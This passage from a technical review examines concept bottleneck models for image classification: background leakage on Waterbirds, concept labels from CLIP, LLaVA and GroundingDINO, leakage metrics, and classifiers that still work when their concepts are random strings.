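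Using this information helps the class predictor during training, because the background predicts the class in 95 per cent of the training images. The post-hoc CBM had an average accuracy of 91.7 per cent, but only 31.6 per cent on its worst group. An ordinary network got 72.6 per cent on its worst group, even though it retains more information about the background, so a classifier's reliance on the background doesn't depend only on how much background information it has. The ordinary network probably also has much better information about the bird, whereas 112 CLIP scores may describe the bird too poorly for the classifier to work well without using the background.

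### Bias in CLIP or leakage through real-valued scores

Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the CBMs. One is bias in CLIP, whose embeddings may link waterbirds' features with the sea. The other is leakage through the CLIP-based CBM's real-valued scores, which they contrast with the yes-or-no scores in the human-labelled one. Both could be true, since bias could add background information to the scores and real values could carry it to the classifier.

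The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in both respects and also in their labels. Under the majority vote that Koh and colleagues introduced, every mallard has the same attributes, whether it is on a lake or in a forest. Even perfect predictions of these labels would therefore contain no information about the background beyond what the species provides. The 53.0 per cent result is roughly what the labels should produce, and is not evidence that the model uses the wings.

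Running the background test on the two missing combinations could separate the explanations. These are CLIP scores reduced to yes or no, and real-valued scores from the human-labelled model. If real values are the cause, the first result should fall towards 50 per cent and the second should rise well above 53. If CLIP's bias is the cause, the background should still be predictable from the yes-or-no CLIP scores but not from the real-valued human-labelled ones. But thresholding discards information of every kind, so a moderate fall in the first result would fit both explanations.

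A more direct test would be to paste the same bird onto water and onto land and record how each CLIP score changes. If the bias explanation is right, attributes typical of waterbirds should score higher on water, and those typical of landbirds should score higher on land. If the changes followed no such pattern, an accidental overlap between text embeddings and the background direction would be enough to explain the leak.

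### From captions to a shorter concept list

Kim and colleagues also built a CBM meant to avoid the problem. They first prompted GPT-3 for concepts, as Oikarinen and colleagues did, but also asked for features that distinguish one class from the other. For Waterbirds, they expanded the two classes into 1,852 bird species and collected 444 concepts.

Next, the pipeline looks for spurious concepts in the training images. LLaVA, an open-source model that answers questions about images, describes each image in a sentence, and GPT-3 extracts keywords from the sentence. The pipeline then computes the correlation between each keyword and the class. If $p_L$ and $p_W$ are the shares of landbird and waterbird captions that contain the word, *p* is its share of all captions and *q* is the share of landbirds, the correlation is

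$$r=(p_L-p_W)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}$$

The method can miss rare words that are strong clues, because their *r* can be low. About 77 per cent of the training birds are landbirds. If "tree" appeared in 60 per cent of landbird captions and 5 per cent of waterbird captions, its *r* would be 0.46. A word that appeared in 5 per cent of landbird captions and no waterbird captions would always indicate a landbird, but its *r* would be only 0.11.

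With a threshold of 0.3, the pipeline flags the words "tree" (0.58), "perched" (0.50), "water" (0.46) and "surrounded" (0.39). The paper also gives the threshold as 0.2, which adds "beach", "bamboo" and "green", as well as "duck" and "seagull". The pipeline then deletes any concept whose text embedding is close to that of a flagged word, reducing the list from 444 concepts to 428.

The deleted concepts included "a palm tree" and "a beach or ocean scene", as intended, but also "a perching posture" and "a green body color". "Green" had a correlation of only 0.24, so deleting "a green body color" fits the lower threshold better. "Green" may have described the forest in the captions, but the deleted concept describes the bird. Perching may also be a real difference between the two kinds of bird, and correlation with the label doesn't distinguish features of a class from features of its surroundings.

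Deleting concepts seems to account for little of the model's advantage. On Metashifts, where the training images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.0 to 75.2 per cent when the threshold was set too high to delete any concepts. That was still higher than the two CLIP-based CBMs, which scored 64.1 and 71.4 per cent.

### Yes-or-no labels from LLaVA

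For the remaining concepts, Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA whether the object in each image had the attribute and turned the answers into yes-or-no labels. Labeling Waterbirds this way took 295 hours on two GPUs. They then trained a network to predict the labels and a separate classifier to predict the class from the concepts.

LLaVA's answers had an average recall of 0.92 against the human labels for the 112 attributes, so LLaVA found most of the attributes that the labels marked as present. But it tended to answer "yes", and its average precision was 0.21, so for a typical attribute, about four in five "yes" answers contradicted the label.

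The CBMs built on these labels were nevertheless much less dependent on the background than those built on CLIP scores.

| Source of the concept scores | Concept list | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (post-hoc CBM) | 112 CUB attributes | 31.6% | 91.7% |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 370 attributes from GPT-3 | 55.0% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA labels | 112 CUB attributes | 80.8% | 83.8% |
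| LLaVA labels | 370 attributes from GPT-3 | 80.5% | 94.1% |
| LLaVA labels | 428 concepts after deletion | 83.2% | 94.2% |
| Human labels | 112 CUB attributes | 85.0% | 98.4% |

Replacing CLIP scores with LLaVA labels while keeping the same attribute list raised worst-group accuracy by 49.2 points with the list of 112 attributes and by 25.5 points with the list of 370. Using the pipeline's own list added about 2.5 points more. Group DRO, which uses background labels, reached 91.4 per cent worst-group accuracy in the same comparison.

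The labels may not account for all of these gains. The LLaVA-based CBM trains its own concept network and uses a four-layer network to predict the class, while the post-hoc CBM keeps CLIP frozen. Kim and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training, which requires background labels for those images. They don't report the background-prediction test for their own model, although it would have been the most direct check.

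Backgrounds also mislead LLaVA. When asked directly whether a bird was a waterbird or a landbird, it classified only 4 per cent of the landbirds on water correctly. In another dataset, LLaVA often described an opener as wooden because it lay on a wooden table.

The pipeline's optional last step, refinement, addresses such mistakes. One model identifies the main object, another draws a box around it, and a third traces its outline. LLaVA then answers the question again with the background removed. Kim and colleagues report this step for only two concepts, both on ImageNet-Opener, a set of can openers and letter openers in which cans are the misleading clue. The share of images that LLaVA called wooden fell from 21 to 3 per cent for can openers and from 41 to 11 per cent for letter openers. Kim and colleagues compared these changes with common knowledge rather than with true labels, so some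 of the "yes" answers that refinement removed may have been correct.

Refinement raised worst-group accuracy on ImageNet-Opener from 80.0 to 90.0 per cent, and average accuracy from 82.4 to 86.1 per cent. The worst-group gain may amount to only four more images classified correctly. All the worst-group accuracies reported on this dataset are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit a group of forty images.

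The finished model still used context. It found "a counter" in every correctly classified image of a can opener, but not in every correctly classified image of a letter opener. The pipeline had removed "a can" from the list of concepts, but kept "a kitchen", "a fridge" and "a mailbox". A counter isn't part of a can opener, though it may help to predict one in these images.

### Finding spurious concepts in a classifier's weights

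In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) examine a classifier's weights to find which correlations it has learned, since captions show only which correlations are in the dataset. Their method, BEE, trains a linear layer on CLIP's image embeddings. The weights for each class start as CLIP's embedding of the class name, and training moves them towards whatever else helps predict the class. Because the weights and CLIP's text embeddings lie in the same space, BEE can measure how close the trained weights are to the embedding of any phrase.

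To get candidate phrases, BEE captions the training images, extracts keywords, and uses a language model and a dictionary of word relations to remove anything related to a class. Păduraru and colleagues call the remaining concepts class-neutral. If $w_k$ are the trained weights for class *k* and $M(c_i)$ is the embedding of concept *i*, the score is

$$s_{k,i}=w_k^{\top}M(c_i)-\min_{k'}w_{k'}^{\top}M(c_i)$$

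Suppose, with invented numbers, that "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 with the weights for "fire truck" and 0.05 with the weights for the least similar class. Its score for "fire truck" is the difference, 0.25. A phrase that was equally close to every class would score 0. But the formula subtracts only the lowest similarity, so a phrase that was close to every class but one would score highly for nearly all of them. BEE sorts the scores for each class and sets the cutoff at the bend in the resulting curve.

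On ImageNet, BEE linked firemen to the class "fire truck". To test this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3 per cent in the second. It labelled 93.4 per cent of the second set "fire truck", although none of those pictures showed one. The firemen were in the pictures, so "firemen" is a spurious concept rather than a hallucinated one. A smaller test with another image generator found a weaker effect, and the classifier got half of the pictures with firefighters right.

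Păduraru and colleagues suspect that such links come more from the dataset than from CLIP, because networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP made similar mistakes. A ResNet-50 recognised only 30.1 per cent of the peafowl with firemen. But another set of trained weights for the same architecture reached 80.1 per cent, and one EfficientNet model reached 98.3 per cent, so not every model depends on a link in the dataset. They say that formally separating the dataset's influence from CLIP's remains an open problem. Both probably matter in the Waterbirds CBM, because CLIP's scores contain information about the background, and training on the skewed dataset leads the class predictor to use it.

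On Waterbirds, BEE linked landbirds to "forest", "bamboo" and "log", and waterbirds to "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard". When Păduraru and colleagues removed every image of a bird on a mismatched background from the training set, an ordinary linear classifier had 43.2 per cent accuracy on its worst group. They reduced the bias by adding a penalty that kept the weights for both classes equally close to BEE's concepts, which raised this accuracy to 57.9 per cent. The same penalty with random class-neutral concepts gave 46.6 per cent. Group DRO didn't help because the groups it would have protected were missing from the training set.

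BEE could also reveal what is hidden in a list of bird attributes, although Păduraru and colleagues did not test it on a CBM. If a post-hoc CBM gives concept *i* the weight $w_{ri}$ for class *r*, all its concepts together act on the image embedding like a single weight vector:

$$W_r=\sum_i w_{ri}\,\frac{C_i}{\lVert C_i\rVert^2}$$

Comparing $W_r$ with "ocean" or "forest" could show that the weighted attributes together detect the background, even though none of them refers to a background. This would work only for backgrounds that someone thought to compare or that appeared in the captions.

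### Eighteen CLIP models on changed backgrounds

Waterbirds has two classes and four kinds of scene. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested 18 CLIP-style models, including newer SigLIP models, on a broader benchmark called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then made 11 more versions of each of the resulting 33,000 images, with changes such as a different size, viewpoint or rotation.

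A drop in accuracy doesn't show that the background caused the mistakes. For that, Agarwal and colleagues developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), where a "concept" is a group of similar image patches rather than a phrase. CCI sorts the patches into clusters and blocks CLIP's attention to one cluster at a time. If *s* is the original similarity between the image and the class name, and $s_k$ is the similarity with cluster *k* blocked, the cluster's importance is

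$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j(s-s_j)}$$

The weights form a heat map for the class that CLIP chose. If CLIP chose wrongly and the map overlaps mainly with the background, the mistake counts as background-driven. If the object drove the mistake, GPT-4o judges whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

The method of Yeo and colleagues gained at most 1.1 points on the CounterAnimal benchmark, where a method that suppresses backgrounds would have little to correct. CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy images and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones, but the background accounted for similar shares of those errors, 6.2 and 7.3 per cent. Most errors were confusions between similar animals.

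The background mattered more on COVAR. The table shows six of the models, and its "errors" columns give the share of each model's mistakes that CCI traced to the background.

| Model and training data | New backgrounds: accuracy | New backgrounds: errors from background | Changed size: accuracy | Changed size: errors from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
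| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Changing the object's size had the largest effect on background errors. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, they rose from about 7 to 25 in every 100 images. In the images with resized objects, background errors outnumbered confusions between similar classes for 14 of the 18 models, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such confusions remained the main source of error throughout.

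Larger models were usually more accurate, but size alone didn't remove the dependence on backgrounds. The paper recommends smaller image patches (the number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width in pixels). These helped the DataComp models greatly, but the share of background errors on new backgrounds was slightly higher for OpenAI's models with smaller patches.

CCI may also underestimate the background's influence. It found a background-driven error in only 7 in 100 images, but changing the background lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. The original background may have helped CLIP choose the right class, and a heat map for the wrong class can't show that this help was lost. The image editor may also have made some objects harder to recognise.

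COVAR scores class names, so it doesn't show how much the score for a concept such as "black wings" changes with the scene. But its images would be suitable for testing this, since each object appears in 20 settings. A faithful score for a visible part should stay nearly the same in all of them.

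## Concept labels supplied by vision-language models, checked against true labels

Some CBMs train a separate concept layer on labels from a vision-language model. These labels are CLIP's scores in the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, and LLaVA's answers in the pipeline of Kim and colleagues. Whether the concept layer learns a mistake in the labels depends on the kind of mistake. Random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of images, but a mistake that recurs whenever an image has some other visible feature does not, because the concept layer can learn to predict it from that feature.

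### Why systematic errors survive training

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give this argument a mathematical form. Let *f*(*x*) be the features that a frozen network computes for image *x*, $c^*(x)$ the true concept labels, and $\tilde c(x)$ the labels from the vision-language model. A linear concept layer predicts $\hat c(x)$ from the features. With the usual losses, each image pushes the weights in proportion to the prediction error times the features, so training settles where the average push is zero:

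$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c(x)-\tilde c(x))\otimes f(x)\big]=0$$

The symbol ⊗ means that every concept's error is multiplied by every feature. To test whether these weights also suit the true labels, replace $\tilde c$ with $c^*$. The difference $\hat c-c^*$ equals $(\hat c-\tilde c)+(\tilde c-c^*)$, and the part in the first bracket contributes nothing on average. The gradient of the true loss is therefore

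$$\nabla J^*\propto\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\otimes f(x)\big]$$

The average product of the label error and each feature is zero if the labels are correct or if the errors are unrelated to every feature. In an example from the paper, a vision-language model predicts "boat" whenever it detects the texture of water. All the errors then fall on pictures of water, so the average for the water feature isn't zero, and the concept layer learns to treat water as a sign of a boat.

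Suppose that of 100 training pictures, 20 show a boat on water, 20 show open water and 60 show land. One labeller marks every picture with water as "boat" and gets 20 labels wrong. Another is wrong at random a quarter of the time, so it gets about 25 wrong.

| Kind of picture | Number | Boat in the picture? | "Boat" labels from the water labeller | "Boat" labels with 25% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
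| Boat on water | 20 | yes | 100% | 75% |
| Open water | 20 | no | 100% | 25% |
| Land | 60 | no | 0% | 25% |

A concept layer that can tell the three kinds of picture apart will learn these percentages as its scores. With a cutoff at 50 per cent, a layer trained on the random labels gives the right answer for every picture, even though those labels contain more mistakes than the water labeller's. A layer trained on the water labeller's labels wrongly predicts "boat" for every picture of open water.

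But random errors in yes-or-no labels don't cancel completely. A wrong label on a picture with a boat is always a "no", so the errors correlate with the boat and pull its score down from 100 to 75 per cent. The gradient is then not exactly zero. The scores are wrong as probabilities, but they all stay on the right side of the cutoff, so a test that counts yes-or-no answers finds no mistakes.

A systematic error can pass into the concept layer only if the network's features can predict it. If the features contained no information about water, the water labeller's mistakes would look random. Most image networks retain such information, as the ordinary network in the Waterbirds test did.

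The derivation assumes a linear concept layer, a loss that matches the layer's output function, and training that reaches the minimum with no penalty on the weights. The label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues uses a different loss, based on cubed scores, so the formula describes it only approximately.

### Coloured shapes with known labels

To test the argument, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of computer-generated images of objects, such as a red striped square, that differ in shape, colour and texture. The true concepts are known for every image. The researchers trained a small network on images of several objects, froze it, and built CBMs on top of it to classify images of single objects into 36 classes.

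They trained the concept layers on four sets of labels. One was the true labels with 25 per cent flipped at random. The others came from CLIP, DINOv3 (a newer image encoder that they paired with text embeddings), and GroundingDINO, the detector that Kazmierczak and colleagues used to find bird parts. They then used two classifiers to predict the class from the concept scores. The trained classifier learned its weights from the class labels, and the fixed classifier applied the true rule that links concepts to classes. Random guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

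| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| GroundingDINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

As expected from the argument, random errors did little harm. The concept layer trained on flipped labels matched only 75 per cent of its training labels, about as many as correct answers would match when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

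The trained classifier hides the failures in the other three rows. If squares get a high score for "striped", it can use that score as evidence of a square, whereas the fixed classifier treats it as evidence of stripes. The same paper finds that a classifier can be accurate even when it uses random projections of the features.

GroundingDINO had the best concept accuracy of the three models but almost the worst possible result for the fixed classifier, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture. If there were three shapes, three textures and four colours, for example, each picture would have three of the ten concepts. Always answering "no" would then be right 70 per cent of the time, but it would give the fixed classifier no information for telling pictures apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that GroundingDINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but struggled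 to detect the concepts in general, which fits this explanation.

For DINOv3, the fixed classifier did better than the concept accuracy would suggest. Concept accuracy depends on the cutoff between "yes" and "no", while a fixed classifier may need only the right concepts to score higher than the others. Another model in the study, trained with true labels on pictures of several objects, supports this. Its learned concept directions almost matched the correct ones (cosine 0.97). Its concept accuracy on single objects was only 70 per cent, but the fixed classifier got 99 per cent of classes right. A badly placed cutoff still matters to someone reading an explanation, because the model reports concepts as present when they are not.

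### Measuring whether errors are systematic

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose checking how large the label errors are and how strongly they correlate with the image features. The average absolute correlation on Elements was 0.142 for GroundingDINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. They prefer GroundingDINO by this criterion, although its labels gave by far the worst result with the fixed classifier.

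The differences between the three averages are small, and a correlation doesn't reflect how many labels are wrong. It can be low even when the labels are useless. For example, a labeller that never answered "yes" would be wrong exactly where the concept is present, so its errors would correlate with any one feature only as strongly as the concept itself does. Those correlations may all be weak if the network spreads each concept over many features. The paper does state that both the size and the correlation of the errors matter, so the correlation was not meant to be the only test.

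Simple shapes on a white background are also very different from the photographs used to train these models, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute GroundingDINO's missed detections to this difference. The results on Elements are good evidence that a trained classifier can hide bad concept scores, but they aren't evidence that labels for photographs are equally bad.

Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the correlation test on the first 50 bird attributes in CUB. The errors of all three models had many statistically significant correlations with the image features. When they flipped 40 per cent of the human labels at random, they found only about as many as chance would produce. But even a weak correlation can be significant in a large set of images, so the test doesn't show how much the errors affect the concept scores. CUB's own labels also complicate the test. If the researchers followed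 the usual practice of giving every image the majority label for its species, a model that correctly found no tail in a photograph would be marked wrong, and such "errors" would depend on the bird's pose.

True labels don't guarantee faithful scores either if they belong to a different kind of picture. With true labels for abstract patterns, a concept layer was 77 per cent accurate on Elements, and the fixed classifier got only 21 per cent of classes right. The trained classifier again got 100 per cent. To predict this kind of failure, Schmalwasser and colleagues train another classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is

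$$\hat d\approx 2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. This distance correlated strongly with the increase in concept errors, at above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, a general dataset of labelled concepts. The estimate requires no concept labels for the new pictures, so a builder can use it before paying anyone to label them.

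### Accepting a concept only if a detector finds it

Unlike CLIP, an object detector has to draw a box around a tail to report one. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) builds a CBM on this idea. A language model first lists concepts for each class, as in the label-free method. The detector GroundingDINO then searches each training image for the concepts listed for that image's class and gives each box a confidence score. A concept is labeled "yes" for an image if at least one of its boxes has a score above a threshold *T*, and "no" otherwise. The method drops any concept that has no such box in any training image.

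A linear concept layer learns to predict these labels from the features of an image network. Srivastava and colleagues also crop some images to one randomly chosen box and mark only that box's concept as present. The crop removes most of the surroundings, so the layer has to recognise a tail from the tail itself. But if the detector draws a box around the wrong thing, the layer learns that mistake. A crop can also show concepts that are labelled absent, such as the black feathers on a tail.

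On five standard benchmarks, VLG-CBM was 4.27 to 51.09 per cent more accurate than earlier models when all were limited to about five effective concepts. Averaged over several limits, its advantage was 0.45 to 29.78 per cent. These figures measure class accuracy, which was perfect for the VLG-CBM that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on Elements. Srivastava and colleagues also compared the five concepts that contributed most to each model's decision on sample photographs, which is more relevant here. They found that VLG-CBM's concepts fitted the pictures, while those of another CBM, LM4CV, often didn't. This supports the use of a detector, but a few sample photographs aren't enough to establish how often VLG-CBM relies on concepts absent from the image.

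Another problem is that a "yes" label partly reveals the image's class, because GroundingDINO looks only for concepts on that class's list. Suppose "long tail" is on the list for orchard orioles but not for magpies. Every magpie then gets the label "no", even though magpies have long tails. A concept layer could match many of these labels by recognising orioles. The label depends on the detector only among orioles, the comparison in which CLIP's own scores did so badly. VLG-CBM's labels could therefore improve on CLIP's if GroundingDINO reliably returned "no" when a tail was out of view.

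Srivastava and colleagues expect the detector to filter out concepts that nobody could see, such as "loud music", which appeared in the label-free model. The filter isn't strict, because one false box anywhere in the training set is enough to keep a concept. VLG-CBM's list for CUB still contained "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse", as Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) found in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*

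### Machine labels against human labels

Debole and colleagues compared labels from CLIP, GroundingDINO and a version of LLaVA with the reference labels of three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes of an object in a room, with 42 concepts such as "green wall", and the task is to decide whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict a person's gender from 39 other attributes, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". CUB has 112 bird attributes. Every model used each dataset's own concepts, so differences between concept lists could not affect the comparison.

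The table gives the precision and recall of the labels, averaged over concepts. CLIP produces similarity scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so Debole and colleagues fitted a cutoff for each concept using true labels from a small part of the test set. This gave CLIP help that it wouldn't have on a dataset without concept labels.

| Labeller | Shapes3d: precision | Shapes3d: recall | CelebA: precision | CelebA: recall | CUB: precision | CUB: recall |
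|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GroundingDINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The labels for Shapes3d were very poor. Each scene has five of the 42 concepts (a floor colour, a wall colour, and the object's colour, size and shape), so answering "yes" at random would give a precision of about 0.12. LLaVA did hardly better. Debole and colleagues doubt that these models are unable to recognise colours and shapes. They suspect that the artificial scenes are too unlike the models' training images, which was also the difficulty with Elements. But the labels for CelebA were unreliable too, although it consists of ordinary photographs.

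GroundingDINO's labels for CUB may not reflect what is visible in each photograph, although they look excellent. LLaVA's precision of 0.92 is also far above the 0.21 that Kim and colleagues found for bird attributes. The two studies used different versions of LLaVA and may have averaged precision differently. The questions may also explain some of the gap, because the newer study's prompt template has a place for the image's class. If the prompt names the species, LLaVA could answer from general knowledge of that species. Such answers would count as correct under CUB's majority labels even when the relevant part of the bird is hidden.

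A similar problem could affect GroundingDINO. VLG-CBM's procedure uses the detector to look only for concepts listed for the image's class. If Debole and colleagues kept this restriction and took each species' list from the reference labels, the detector could hardly produce a false positive. Testing it for all 112 attributes on every photograph, without naming the species, would be fairer. Using reference labels made separately for each photograph would be better still.

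### Good classes from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the machine labels and compared them with a CBM trained on the reference labels. The F1 score combines precision and recall for the predicted class, with a perfect score of 1. The concept score is the area under a curve (AUC), averaged over all concepts.

| Model and source of its labels | Shapes3d: class F1 | Shapes3d: concept AUC | CelebA: class F1 | CelebA: concept AUC | CUB: class F1 | CUB: concept AUC |
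|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Simple CBM, LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, GroundingDINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The label-free CBM predicted classes nearly as well as the ordinary CBM on Shapes3d and CUB, and better on CelebA, even though its concept scores were much worse on all three. On CUB, VLG-CBM had much better concept scores than the label-free CBM but predicted the species less well, so choosing between them by class accuracy would favour the model with the worse concept scores.

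The low AUC values call for some caution. Debole and colleagues describe the measure as the area under the ROC curve, for which chance is 0.5. A value of 0.25 would then mean that pictures with a concept usually score lower than pictures without it, so reversing the scores would produce a good detector. This seems unlikely for CLIP, and the values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where chance equals the share of pictures that have the concept. Comparing models on the same dataset is safer than comparing their values with 0.5.

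The study also found that the score for one concept could contain information about others. On Shapes3d, the "green object" score in both CLIP-based models also contained information about green and lime floors and walls. This resembles CLIP's mistakes with the lemon and the eggplant. On CelebA, the "wearing lipstick" score from the LLaVA-based model also reflected arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. Such a score can help predict gender even when it is wrong about lipstick.

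To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, with the weakest first. They train one classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. With *k* concepts in total, the leakage is

$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_1^{\text{model}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\big)$$

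where *Z* rescales the result so that its maximum is 1. If the true labels for a few nearly irrelevant attributes gave an F1 of 0.55, for example, and the model's scores for them gave 0.90, the extra 0.35 would count as leakage. In a test with simulated concepts, random scores gave a leakage of 0.02, and scores that mostly copied the class gave 0.96.

On CelebA, leakage was 0.99 for the LLaVA-based CBM, 0.92 for VLG-CBM, 0.53 for the label-free CBM and 0.42 for LaBo. It was also 0.41 for the ordinary CBM, so reference labels didn't prevent it. On CUB, leakage was 0.02 or less for all the models with machine labels, but their concepts weren't necessarily sound. Leakage measures only the information in the concept scores beyond what the true labels provide, and a bird's true attributes already identify its species well. A model can therefore predict the species from concept scores that don't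 match their names and still show almost no leakage.

The 2025 preprint of *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* concluded that poorer labels lead to higher leakage, depending on the dataset. The journal version keeps that sentence but adds that the results show no direct correlation between label quality and leakage. There is much stronger evidence linking poor labels to inaccurate concepts. On CUB, GroundingDINO's labels agreed best with the reference labels, and VLG-CBM, which uses them, had the most accurate concepts of the four models trained on machine labels.

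### Correcting the scores with a few human labels

Labelling every image by hand would avoid CLIP's mistakes, but builders use CLIP to avoid the cost of hand labelling. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which people label a small part of the training set and a statistical method spreads their labels to the other images. A contrastive training method from 2024 also combined CLIP with a few human concept labels.

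The new method, VH-CBM, keeps the image encoder frozen and fits a Gaussian process to the human labels for each concept. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from labelled points nearby, and its uncertainty grows as those points get further away. The influence of one image embedding $z_a$ on another, $z_b$, is

$$K(z_a,z_b)=\alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_a-z_b\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

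where α sets the overall scale and ρ determines how quickly the influence fades. With both set to 1, a labelled picture at a distance of 0.5 has an influence of 0.88, and one at a distance of 2 has an influence of 0.14. For concepts that exclude one another, such as the possible colours of an object, a softmax ensures that a high probability for "red" lowers the probability for "blue". A linear layer then learns to predict the class from these concept scores, using the whole training set.

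The method learns what a concept such as "tail" looks like from labelled pictures, so it avoids CLIP's unreliable comparison between image and text. Debole and colleagues argue that CLIP's embeddings can be usefully arranged overall even when individual similarity scores are wrong. This agrees with the earlier finding that linear classifiers could recover the pairings of colours and objects from CLIP's image embeddings alone.

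In tests on four datasets, VH-CBM predicted concepts more accurately than CBMs that relied only on vision-language models, even when people had labelled as little as 1 per cent of the images. Its concept probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning they were closer to how often the concept was present. Concept accuracy rose steadily with more labels. Labelling 1 per cent of a training set like the one in the CelebA comparison, with 25,000 faces and 39 attributes, would take 9,750 yes-or-no answers instead of 975,000.

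Whether this would correct the score for a hidden tail depends on which pictures people label. If they label only whole cats with visible tails, a close-up of a cat's face may lie near these pictures in the embedding space because it also shows a cat, and the Gaussian process would then give it a high score for "tail". A few close-ups labelled "no tail" could correct this if the embeddings separate close-ups from whole cats. VH-CBM can use its uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label, but it didn't choose the images in the experiments, so someone would still have to make sure that the labelled set included close-ups.

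## Classifiers that work with random strings as concepts

A CBM can predict classes accurately even when its concepts have wrong labels or meaningless names. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave a CBM random strings of letters as its concepts, such as "gsankm" and "qkfns". It still classified more than 85 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy also exceeded 85 per cent when the concepts were words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio".

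The model had the same structure as the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues. A frozen ResNet-50 turned each image into a list of features. A linear layer then turned the features into concept scores, and was trained to match the image-text similarities from SAIL, a vision-language model comparable to CLIP. A second linear layer used these scores to classify the image. For comparison, a linear classifier trained directly on the features was 91.3 per cent accurate.

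### Two linear layers act as one

Let $f(x)$ be the *d* features of an image, $W_c$ the matrix that turns them into *K* concept scores, and $W_F$ the matrix that turns the scores into class scores. Then

$$W_F\big(W_c f(x)\big)=(W_F W_c)f(x)=Wf(x)$$

so the model computes the same thing as a single linear layer on the features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

An invented example with two features shows how meaningless scores can produce the right class. Suppose that an image is a cat if $f_1$ is larger than $f_2$, and a car otherwise. Two strings happen to get these scores:

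$$c_{\text{gsankm}}=2f_1+f_2,\qquad c_{\text{qkfns}}=f_1+f_2$$

Neither score has anything to do with cats, but weights of 2 and −3 give

$$2c_{\text{gsankm}}-3c_{\text{qkfns}}=f_1-f_2$$

which is positive for every cat and negative for every car. With only "gsankm" on the list, the classifier would fail. A cat with features (3, 1) and a car with features (2, 3) would both score 7.

The concept classifier can reproduce a linear classifier with weights *W* only if each row of *W* is a weighted sum of the rows of $W_c$. If $W_c$ has *d* independent rows and the final weights are unrestricted, it can reproduce any linear classifier on the features. Rescaling the concept scores doesn't change this, because the final layer can undo it. With fewer independent rows, it can exactly reproduce only the classifiers whose weights are weighted sums of those rows.

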